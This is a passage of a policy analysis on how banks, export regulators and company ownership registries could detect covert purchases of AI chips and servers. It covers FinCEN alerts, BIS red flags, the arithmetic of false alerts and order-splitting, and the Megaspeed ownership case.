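FinCEN has not published a notice specifically about AI chips. Its list of key terms, last updated in July 2026, includes terms for timeshare fraud and fraud in Minnesota's child nutrition programmes, but GLOBALEXPORT is still the only general term for export controls. Later notices don't seem to cover AI chips either. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) lists alerts on student aid and cryptocurrency scams between July and September, and EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) covers an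 October alert about transfers directed by foreign agents.

FinCEN could write a notice on chips. Newsroom America's list of the agency's recent releases includes a similarly narrow alert about Iranian aviation procurement. FinCEN may also have warned banks about chips privately, since it doesn't make all its advisories public.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives exporters of AI chips 11 detailed red flags and seven recommended checks. A bank could apply some of them using its customer files, which would show, for example, whether a company had given a lawyer's office as its address or had a parent company in China.

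BIS also tells exporters to check whether a customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began. This check would have flagged ALX Solutions, which its owners formed 20 days after the licensing requirement took effect. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and many legitimate AI companies are just as young. BIS's red flag for customers that received no advanced chips before October 2022 has the same problem, because it would cover a large part of today's AI industry.

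Two of the red flags are specific to data centres and cloud companies. One applies if a data centre can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, and the other if a cloud company can't confirm its users are not headquartered in China. BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 MW (enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents) or more.

An exporter can ask for a written statement about power and send someone to the site. A bank that only processes the payment can't easily do either, but a bank that lends money for the building would know roughly what the operator had built. The operator's own bank would also see payments for electricity, which might have exposed Company-1.

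Cloud customers are harder for a bank to judge. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. A bank might see a Chinese company paying a large cloud bill in Malaysia, but it couldn't tell from the payment how many chips the company was using or whether the chips' supplier had obtained a licence.

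The most useful red flag for banks might be payment by someone other than the declared end user, which BIS left out of its 2025 list. Morrison Foerster recommends that banks watch for it, and the cases support this advice. ALX allegedly received about $1 million from a company in China and further payments from other companies there and in Hong Kong, none of which was listed as receiving the chips. In the Houston case, one defendant who has pleaded guilty received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China.

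Prosecutors say the Janford scheme brought in nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. Those payments alone might not have worried a bank, because foreign buyers send money to Florida for property. A bank would still need to see the end-user declaration to use this red flag.

### What banks reported about Russia

FinCEN found 333 reports mentioning the Russian alerts among those that banks and other firms filed between 28 June 2022 and 12 July 2023. They described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, an average of about $3 million per report. The total isn't a reliable measure of illegal trade, because it includes attempted payments, updates to earlier reports and wider networks that might be involved. EconoTimes similarly cautions that FinCEN's later figures can include lawful activity.

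US banks filed 96 per cent of the 333 reports. The banks' share varies a lot by crime. Pape (2026), in *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling*, found that banks filed only about 3 per cent of the human-smuggling reports FinCEN counted, though those reports covered 61 per cent of the money. Server purchases resemble the Russian trade more than human smuggling, since companies make them in large payments through ordinary accounts. A campaign to find covert compute could therefore concentrate on banks and leave out casinos and most money-transfer shops.

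Banks seem to have been best at spotting suspicious activity when a customer's payments changed. One American manufacturer of fluid-handling parts received wires from Russia until October 2022. When the wires began coming from a company in Central Asia instead, the manufacturer's bank suspected that the goods were still going to Russia. Banks could now look for a similar shift in payments for AI servers, from Malaysia to a country outside the new licensing rule. This comparison would not work for a front company with a new account, because the bank would have no earlier payments to check against.

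Most payment details didn't specify the exported item. Banks worked out the company's industry from customer files, invoices and online research, and most of the companies they reported had links to electronics. Such a link was often enough to make a sale connected with Russia look suspicious, but it would be much less informative for AI hardware, because a bank would have to distinguish AI servers from all the other electronics that companies buy.

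Some of the reported transactions dated back to April 2016, six years before the first alert, so banks had evidently gone back through old records. Reports of old transactions could help BIS reconstruct how a company obtained its hardware, but they would come too late to stop the purchase.

FinCEN has received far fewer reports related to Russian export controls than to cryptocurrency investment scams, in which criminals persuade victims to put money into fake investments. It counted 33,904 scam reports between September 2023 and December 2025, covering about $12.7 billion. That is around 1,200 a month, compared with 27 for Russian export controls, although the average scam report involved only about $375,000.

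There may be far more scams than illegal exports, so the comparison doesn't prove that banks are 45 times worse at spotting the exports. But scams also have victims, who can complain to their bank when the money disappears. In a covert server purchase, the seller has been paid and the buyer has the servers, so neither has a reason to complain.

### What the reports achieved

BIS says the Russian reports helped it open new investigations and strengthen existing ones. These investigations led to detentions and seizures of goods. The reports also helped BIS add companies to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The detentions are good evidence that at least some bank reports were useful before the goods reached their destination, because agents can't detain a shipment that has already arrived.

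We can't tell how often that happened. In its published analysis, BIS didn't say how many investigations or seizures there were, or how many of the 333 reports contributed to them. It also didn't compare the reports with other sources of leads. Morrison Foerster gives cargo detentions, whistleblowers and BIS's own checks on end users as examples of how export investigations begin. The firm doesn't mention bank reports, but it doesn't present its list as complete.

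There is even less evidence about AI chips. When the agencies introduced GLOBALEXPORT, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, predicted that it would lead to more investigations and Entity List actions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Joint Alert With FinCEN Will Result in More Export Enforcement Leads*. FinCEN said then that a joint strike force was prioritizing cases involving advanced semiconductors. Three years later, neither agency seems to have published how many reports used the term, let alone how many concerned AI chips.

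Key terms are valuable because FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, and 333 reports would be about one in 14,000 of them. FinCEN doesn't appear to publish the share of SARs that investigators use, and the available figures measure different things. One operation near the Mexican border drew on about 87,000 SARs and more than a million reports of large cash transactions, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Those SARs equal less than 2 per cent of a year's filings. They were analysed by computer, so the figure doesn't show how many contained a useful lead or how many a person read.

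### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detection rule would produce mostly false alerts if covert purchases were rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that banks process 100,000 large server payments a year, of which 100 are covert. Suppose also that monitoring software flags 80 per cent of the covert payments and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. It would produce 80 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so under 4 per cent of alerts would be correct.

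The software is 40 times as likely to flag a covert payment as an honest one (80 per cent divided by 2 per cent). But honest payments outnumber covert ones by 999 to 1, so the software still produces about 25 false alerts for every correct one. To make half the alerts correct, investigators would need further information that was 25 times as common among flagged covert payments as among flagged honest ones.

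Suppose BIS could compare each alert with the end user declared to the server maker, and the payer and end user didn't match in 75 per cent of the flagged covert purchases and 5 per cent of the honest ones. BIS then checks whether the declared site has enough power for the servers. Suppose it doesn't in 90 per cent of the remaining covert cases and 10 per cent of the remaining honest ones.

| Information used | Covert purchases flagged | Honest purchases flagged | Alerts that are right |
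|---|---|---|---|
| Bank data only | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| Plus a mismatch between payer and end user | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| Plus too little power at the declared site | 54 | 10 | 84% |

Investigators could manage 64 cases much more easily than 2,078, but they would now miss 46 of the 100 covert purchases. The real improvement is also probably smaller, because both checks may flag the same honest companies. For example, a legitimate reseller might take payment from one company, ship to another, and have no data centre of its own.

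The assumed number of covert purchases matters just as much. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI chips, although the two figures use different units and dates. If 3,000 of the 100,000 payments were covert, the bank's rule alone would produce 2,400 correct alerts and 1,940 false ones, so 55 per cent of alerts would be correct. Banks might therefore be much better at finding smuggling, which is fairly common, than at finding a handful of secret training projects.

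Banks don't normally have the end-user declarations or power figures used in the table, but they could ask their customers. In September 2026 American regulators confirmed that banks may ask about the purpose of a payment without breaching the secrecy of suspicious activity reports, according to Morrison Foerster's quarterly review. A covert buyer could lie, and would learn from the question that the bank was interested in the payment.

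The power check would also fail for many covert clusters. It works on smugglers because they send the servers somewhere else, but a company secretly training a model needs a site with enough electricity to run its servers. To find that company, investigators would need to compare the delivery address with a register of licensed or declared clusters. If large clusters had to be registered, a bank could ask for the site's registration number before releasing the payment.

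## Splitting purchases to stay below thresholds

A buyer who expects banks or sellers to question one large order could place many small ones instead. Criminals have long split cash deposits this way, which investigators call structuring. The thresholds for AI chips are different. Each extra order gives someone another chance to notice the scheme.

### Structuring in cash

US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Unlike a SAR, this report doesn't require suspicion. To avoid the report, a drug dealer with $50,000 in cash might make six deposits of about $8,300 on different days.

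Congress banned structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid a report, in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, according to a bulletin from the OTS, a former regulator of savings banks. *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners defines the offence to include cash transactions of any size, at any number of banks and on any number of days, if the aim is to evade the report. Structuring is one of the few AML offences that can apply to clean money, so a shopkeeper who splits honest takings to avoid the report also breaks the law.

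Banks look for structuring partly by adding transactions together. Since 1987 they have had to treat several cash transactions on the same day as one if they know they are for the same person. Over longer periods they look for patterns, such as repeated deposits just under $10,000 or money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting.

Repeated transactions just below a reporting threshold don't prove that a customer is evading it. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, and tells banks to check the account's history before drawing a conclusion. In FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), regulators confirmed that amounts near $10,000 don't by themselves require a SAR. The bank must have some reason to suspect evasion.

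The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, Congress's audit office. A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $30,000. By contrast, FinCEN has lowered the threshold for money-transfer shops in certain areas near the Mexican border, which must report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until 1 March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

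### The thresholds that matter for chips

Companies normally pay for AI servers by wire, so the cash threshold is irrelevant. US banks must keep records of wire transfers of $3,000 or more and pass identifying details to the next bank. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the record-keeping threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and FinCEN proposed the same change to the threshold for passing on details.

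The agencies withdrew both proposals on 9 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026), they had received nearly 3,000 comments, and some commenters warned of costs to small institutions and trouble for people sending money to relatives abroad. The agencies said they withdrew the proposals because of the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law. They would need a new round of public comment to revive the idea.

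The withdrawal barely affects the detection of hardware purchases. At the lowest price in the first section's table, one H100 costs $17,700, nearly six times the existing threshold. Keeping each payment for a 16 H100e cluster below $3,000 would take at least 95 transfers, which any distributor would find strange. Splitting the payments this way could also be a crime. The formal definition of structuring refers only to cash, but FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) extends the idea to people who split transfers to avoid the $3,000 record-keeping rule.

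The $5,000 threshold for SARs is no easier to avoid, because it applies to the combined value of related transactions. The Senate bill would raise it to $10,000, still less than the price of one H100. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may take account of how long a bank has known a customer. This might matter more than the higher threshold, because if it led to lighter checks on old customers, it would favour an established company buying covertly over a new front company.

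Sellers set their own thresholds, such as the eight-server trigger for inspections at Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary (64 chips if each server holds the usual eight). A buyer who placed smaller orders to avoid inspection would not be structuring in the legal sense, because the inspection is company policy, not a banking rule. Lying to the seller about who was buying could still be fraud, as prosecutors allege in Singapore. The seller could respond as the Treasury did in 1987, by adding up orders from related customers, but it would need to do so over months because a buyer has no reason to place all the orders in one day.

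Quantity matters less in export law. An exporter needs a licence to send even one advanced AI chip to China, so a smuggler can't make a shipment legal by shrinking it. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 included a quantity exemption that would have let many foreign buyers receive chips equivalent to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Because the allowance was annual, splitting orders would not have increased it, but buying through several companies might have. The clearest quantity threshold now is in BIS's November 2026 rule, which limits computing power for Chinese companies to that of about 760 H100s.

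The lowest threshold of all, 16 H100e, exists only in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose a buyer wants 10,000 H100s, which is 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and splits the purchase into *n* orders. If a bank reports each order independently with probability *p*, the chance that every order goes unreported is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that a bank reports at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

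| Orders | Servers per order | Chance of a report on each order | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 2% | 64% |
| 200 | 6 or 7 | 2% | 98% |
| 200 | 6 or 7 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 6 or 7 | 0.1% | 18% |

These probabilities are invented, since nobody seems to have published real ones for server purchases. In this example, going from 50 orders to 200 helps the buyer only if the risk on each order falls to less than about a quarter of what it was. In general, splitting helps only if the risk per order falls by a larger factor than the number of orders rises.

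Whether splitting purchases lowers the risk of detection depends on what makes an order suspicious. With a fixed threshold like Supermicro's, the risk may drop sharply for orders just below it. But if a bank is suspicious because an estate agent is buying servers, the estate agent gains little by buying fewer at a time. Most of the financial warning signs in the chip-smuggling cases concerned who was paying or what business they were in, not the size of the payment. Splitting therefore looks more useful for avoiding sellers' inspections than for avoiding banks' suspicion.

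In the Singapore case, two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions. If each transaction had an independent 2 per cent chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report would have been 56 per cent. Police haven't said that the companies split the purchases to avoid attention, and businesses often place repeat orders for ordinary reasons.

### When the orders are connected

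The formula assumes that a report on one order doesn't change the chance of a report on another. But front companies often share an address, a director, a bank or a shipper. Suppose all 50 orders in the first row go to the same warehouse, and there is a separate 50 per cent chance that an analyst notices the shared address and reports the group. The chance of at least one report then rises from 64 to 82 per cent.

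Connections can also help the buyer. Suppose all 50 orders go through one bank, and there is an even chance that its software can't recognise this kind of purchase. If it can, it has a 4 per cent chance of catching each order. The average risk per order is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one report falls to 44 per cent, because in half the cases the bank misses every order. Using many banks would make the buyer less dependent on one bank's software and make it harder for any bank to see the whole pattern.

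Even when a firm files a report, investigators may not notice it. Firms filed more than 28.7 million reports of all kinds under the US Bank Secrecy Act in fiscal 2025, or about 78,000 a day, according to the Cato Institute (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4 per cent of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

If investigators recognised the importance of 5 per cent of reports about covert server orders, the chance of detecting any one order would fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of detecting at least one of 50 would fall from 64 per cent to 5 per cent. The 5 per cent figure may be too low, because investigators have more reason to read a SAR than a routine cash report. It may also be too high, because realising that a report concerns a secret cluster is harder than opening it. If an investigator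 recognised one order, a shared address or bank account could lead them to the other 49.

### What splitting costs the buyer

Placing 200 orders through one company would achieve little, because the seller and the bank could add them up. The buyer needs more front companies and people to run them, and each company needs its own bank account and a believable reason to buy servers.

By the same formula, if 50 front companies each have two employees who know the secret, and each employee has a 1 per cent chance of telling somebody, the chance that at least one talks is 63 per cent. An anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation, so a leak may be a bigger danger to the buyer than a bank report. The buyer could tell the employees less, but then some of them might ask why they were ordering servers for a company with no data centre.

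Small orders probably also cost more per chip, because the buyer loses volume discounts and may have to use resellers who add their own margins. No published estimate of this extra cost seems to exist for AI hardware. The Zhou servers roughly doubled in price on resale, but that increase also reflects scarcity in China and the risk of smuggling, so it is a poor guide to the cost of splitting alone.

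Hardware bought in small lots over many months may not match. In the usual training method, chips regularly exchange results, so faster chips can be left waiting for the slowest. Engineers can reduce this idle time by giving slower chips less work, but they would still have to make different servers and networking equipment work together.

### Many small clusters training together

A buyer might also keep the servers at separate sites instead of assembling them in one place. In distributed training, each site uses a different part of the training data to calculate how the model should change, and the sites combine their results over the internet. A developer could in principle use many sites of less than 16 H100e each, none of which would have to be declared under the draft treaty if it operated alone.

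The draft already bans splitting chips up to stay below the threshold, because it counts them as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Much like the law against cash structuring, this stops people from getting around a limit by dividing the total into smaller amounts. Enforcing the ban is harder, because if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny any connection with the others.

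The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises research into this problem by a colleague of the treaty's drafters. The drafters had relied partly on ordinary internet connections being too slow for training. The researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well distributed training would work at larger scales than anyone has tried.

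The researcher's main remedy is a second limit, on memory. A site would have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters for older chips such as the 80-gigabyte A100, which has as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of the computing power. The memory limit would reduce the number of A100s allowed at an undeclared site from about 50 to 16. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

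Such an operation would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI expects some of the technicians to report it, particularly if the treaty rewarded and protected whistleblowers. The coalition would also locate most existing chips at the start, leaving fewer for a secret network. Inspectors could visit suspicious or randomly chosen sites and look for evidence linking them to other sites, although the operators could disguise their internet traffic.

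MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret. It doesn't give a probability, but the formula supports its argument. With 10,000 sites, a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure at each would mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one exposure. Bank records aren't on MIRI's list of detection methods, but they could help inspectors connect the sites. At the prices in the first section, 10,000 sites of 16 H100e would cost $2.8 billion to $6 billion, and someone would have to distribute that money among the supposedly unrelated owners.

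The argument is much weaker for small networks. A site with 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the draft treaty's training limit, so eight such sites could reach it in about three months if they lost no time to slow connections. The hardware for all eight would cost $2.3 million to $4.8 million. A training run of that size would be far short of frontier scale, but continuing past the limit would violate the treaty. If each site placed one order, with the same 2 per cent risk per order, the chance that a bank reported at least one of the eight purchases would be 15 per cent.

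## Company ownership registries

Eight small companies that buy servers for one hidden developer may use different banks and addresses, but they are all linked to that developer. Governments record such links in beneficial-ownership registries, which list the people who ultimately own or control companies.

### How layers hide a buyer

The simplest layer is a nominee, a person named as a company's director or shareholder on someone else's behalf. A nominee director signs contracts on that person's instructions, and a nominee shareholder holds shares under a private agreement to pass the votes and profits on to them. Both arrangements can be lawful. Some countries, including Singapore, require a local director, so foreign firms often hire one.

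Most registries record only people whose stake reaches a threshold, usually about 25 per cent. If five partners own 20 per cent each, none of them reaches it, and the company typically names a senior manager instead. A chain of companies can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer owns 60 per cent of company A, which owns 40 per cent of company B. The developer's indirect stake in B is 24 per cent (60 per cent of 40 per cent), just under the threshold, but it controls A and can therefore cast all of A's votes in B. European and American rules also count control, so they should reveal the developer if the company reports honestly.

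Trusts separate the legal owner of shares from whoever benefits from them. A trustee holds the shares, and the document naming the beneficiaries is usually private. If the trustee can choose who gets the money, there may be no beneficiary with a fixed stake for a registry to record.

Ownership chains that cross borders take longer to trace. If a Malaysian buyer belongs to a Singaporean company, which belongs to one in the British Virgin Islands, an investigator needs answers from three governments. Registries do not help when an established technology firm buys covertly in its own name, because even correct ownership records reveal nothing about the servers.

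### What a registry contains

A company usually files its ownership information itself or pays an agent to do so. It gives each owner's name, date of birth, address and type of stake, and must report later changes. In many countries nobody checks whether the information is true. An extract from the Government of Indonesia, *Beneficiary Owner PT. ICS Remedy Consulting* (2026), lists a man in England as holding more than 25 per cent of a Bali consultancy. According to a notice underneath, companies report the data themselves and are responsible for its accuracy.

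Britain opened a free public register of company owners in 2016. Two years later, the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed about 4,000 owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. Most of these ages were probably typing errors, but the registrar had accepted them. In November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and owners to prove their identity. That should keep out invented people, but a nominee with a real passport would still pass. Nobody seems to have measured how often any registry names the wrong owner, which would require knowing the right one from another source.

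Police and financial intelligence units can search most registries, banks can search many of them, and the public can search a few. An investigator would start with a company name from a payment or customs record and look up its registration number, directors, owners and address. The investigator would then find other companies with the same owner or director and add up what they all bought. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, used a similar method in its work on Nvidia chips, combining Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records.

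These links would also help BIS keep its Entity List up to date. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that procurement networks keep shifting to new intermediaries. A registry could show that a new company has the same owner as a listed one, unless the owner has registered it under a new nominee.

### Whether formation agents ask for identity

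Many people who want a shell company buy it from a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients and often supplies directors and an address. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. To test whether they do, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (*Global Shell Games*) sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries.

*Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014) is one researcher's account of a study in which the team emailed shell company providers under 21 invented identities. The researchers posed as international consultants who wanted to buy a shell company and asked what identity documents the provider needed. Some emails included a warning sign, such as a possible link to terrorism, and the researchers compared the replies with those to a neutral version.

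IFC Review's *Global Shell Games* reports that 48 per cent of all replies contained no request for certified identity documents and 22 per cent contained no request for any identity documents. The researchers converted such rates into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company without documents. A 5 per cent failure rate gives a count of 20. By the same arithmetic, a 22 per cent rate means one such reply in every four to five.

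If providers behaved independently, a customer who received ten replies would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that asked for nothing. If only 5 per cent of providers asked for nothing, the customer would need about 50 replies for the same chance. Sending 50 emails takes little work, so better average compliance would do little to stop a determined buyer.

Providers in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (AJPS, 2014). Hints of terrorism made providers less likely to reply or to offer an anonymous company. Telling them about the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. But *Global Shell Games*, the researchers' original report, found that providers demanded certified documents far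 less often when the supposed customer offered to pay extra to avoid the rules. A developer with $177 million to spend on servers could easily afford to pay extra.

These rates come from email replies, not completed sales, so some providers might have asked for documents later. The rates are also old, since the original experiment took place in 2011 and 2012 (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*). A shell company also needs a bank account before it can wire money to a server maker, which gives a bank a chance to ask who owns it.

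### Megaspeed's owners

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the best public test case for what ownership records can reveal about a large chip buyer. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware (about 136,000 chips) between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs data cited by Thairath Online, a Thai news site. American investigators have been examining whether some of the chips went to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

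Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group. It took its present name in March 2023, when ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Thairath Online reports that Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, controlled that company. In November 2023 Huang Le Limited sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singaporean company that Thairath Online calls a shell belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean.

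*Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reports that Singapore's company records list Swiftdata as the holder of all 10 million Megaspeed shares and Tan as the only director of both companies. These records establish who legally owns Megaspeed and when ownership changed, but not whether Tan acts for himself. Nobody has publicly proved that he is a nominee.

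The filings also don't make clear who ran Megaspeed. They show Alice Huang's eight months as managing director ending in November 2023. But American and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025, and a US government statement summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes her as chief executive at that time. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A bank that relied on the filings could have missed her role for about 19 months.

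When Liang visited Swiftdata's address in November 2026, she found a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for more than four years. The firm's co-founder said he didn't know Swiftdata or Megaspeed and suspected that someone had used his address without permission. But his firm has the same company secretary as both companies, so an automated search for companies connected with Swiftdata would have returned it, even though he says he has nothing to do with Swiftdata. Many unrelated companies use the same professional secretaries and office addresses, so such links need to be checked by hand.

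The overseas affiliates also share an officer, 29-year-old Kai Kang. Reuters found that he was the only listed officer of the American and Australian affiliates and a listed director of Megaspeed companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026). Kang had given a newsagent's shop in rural Victoria as his home, but his mother, who ran the shop, said he lived in Shanghai and had no role in her business. A bank could have discovered much of this before opening an account, and would have had good reason to ask more questions.

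Megaspeed's accounts show more about its funding than its list of shareholders does. Its assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, while its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion. The shareholder's stake was therefore only about $10 million at the end of 2023, and AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports a $20 million loss the following year. Nearly all the money for the hardware must have come from lenders, suppliers or customers, whom even a perfectly accurate ownership registry would not list.

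Other corporate records point to one possible source of Megaspeed's funding. In June 2024 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company belonging to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips.

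The pledge doesn't prove this. Megaspeed rents computing power to Alibaba at many sites, according to a news summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a customer that had paid in advance might want the same security as a lender. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Still, the pledge led reporters to a connection they couldn't have found among the shareholders, so an investigator looking for a hidden buyer should also search records of secured debts.

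C4ADS concluded only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. The authorities may know more, because Singapore keeps a separate register of companies' controllers that the public can't search. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister said his country's investigation was continuing (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

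### Europe opens its registries and closes them again

In 2015 the European Union required member states to create central registries of company owners. Authorities could search them freely, banks could use them for customer checks, and other people had to show a legitimate interest. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from a law firm that sold offshore companies, a 2018 directive gave any member of the public access to basic details, including an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and stake.

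A company and an individual owner challenged Luxembourg's version of the rule. The owner argued that publication would expose him and his family to risks such as kidnapping and extortion. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement to give the general public access to ownership information.

The judges accepted that fighting money laundering was important enough to justify some loss of privacy. But they considered this loss serious, because anyone could use the information to build a picture of a person's wealth and investments, and the owner could do little to prevent misuse once strangers had copied the data. Governments had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define. The court replied that this didn't justify opening the registries to everyone, and said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest.

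Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed public access within days of the ruling, and other countries followed. Supporters of open registries object that reporters often don't know which company matters until they have searched widely, and that applying for access slows them down or reveals what they are investigating. Government investigators kept the same access as before, so the ruling mainly affected outsiders such as journalists, who found much of the public evidence about Megaspeed.

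A 2024 directive tries to settle the dispute by presuming that journalists, civil society groups and academics have a legitimate interest if their work is connected with preventing money laundering, its predicate offences or terrorist financing. Businesses about to deal with a company can also apply if they want to avoid a link to these crimes, which might let a server maker check a new customer. But a researcher looking for a covert cluster might not qualify if the buyer's money was clean and the purchase broke no law. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt the access rules.

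### The American law and its reversal

The United States had no national ownership registry when Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. The Act required many companies to tell FinCEN about anyone who owned at least 25 per cent or had substantial control. Reporting began on 1 January 2024. The registry was never public, but law enforcement agencies could request information, and the law also allowed banks to request it with the customer's consent.

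The Act had large gaps even before the government narrowed it. Ordinary creditors didn't count as owners, so a lender like the one alleged in the Megaspeed case would not have appeared in the registry. A company was exempt if it had a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in annual US revenue. This exemption would have covered many established technology firms. The Act was better suited to identifying the owners of companies like Janford, the supposed estate agent in Tampa.

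BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations* (2026) describes how court challenges disrupted enforcement. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted domestic companies from beneficial ownership reporting, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. FinCEN also said it would delete the information US persons had already submitted, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

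A company formed abroad must still report if it registers to do business in a US state and no other exemption applies. It has 30 days to do so and needs to name only its non-American owners. A foreign investment fund needs to name only one non-American with substantial control, if there is one, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). States can also impose their own rules. Since January 2026, New York has required foreign limited liability companies registered there to disclose their owners, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

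Supporters of the exemption argue that millions of honest small businesses had to file and faced penalties for mistakes, while criminals could lie. Banks also already collect ownership information. Thomson Reuters' *Domestic Entities Off the Hook for Beneficial Ownership Reporting Under Final Rule* quotes the Treasury's argument that the Act gives it broad authority to exempt companies. To use that authority, the Treasury must find that collecting the information would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful for national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

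Supporters of the original Act doubt that domestic companies meet this condition, since Congress passed the law largely because criminals were using anonymous American companies. The exemption also depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A Singaporean company that registers in Texas to buy servers must report its foreign owners, but if it forms a Texas subsidiary to buy them, the subsidiary doesn't have to report anyone.

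The critics have the better argument about the registry's usefulness against covert compute purchases, because a false filing was itself an offence. A developer who bought servers through a shell company with honestly earned money might commit no other crime, so the false filing would have given investigators something to pursue. But there is little public evidence of what the registry achieved in the 15 months before the interim rule, so the benefits lost are mostly potential ones.

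### Tracing an American shell that buys servers

Suppose a Delaware company with no website orders $5 million of servers for a warehouse in Texas. Delaware doesn't require formation papers to name the owners, FinCEN has no ownership filing for the company, and the buyer makes no customs declaration if a distributor already has the servers in the country. The IRS normally has the name of a responsible person from the company's tax number application, but privacy law restricts who can see it.

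The company's bank is therefore the most promising source of ownership information. Under a rule in force since 2018, banks must ask most companies opening an account to name everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The bank must verify that these people exist, for example by checking a passport, but it may generally take the company's word that they are the real owners unless it has reason to doubt it.

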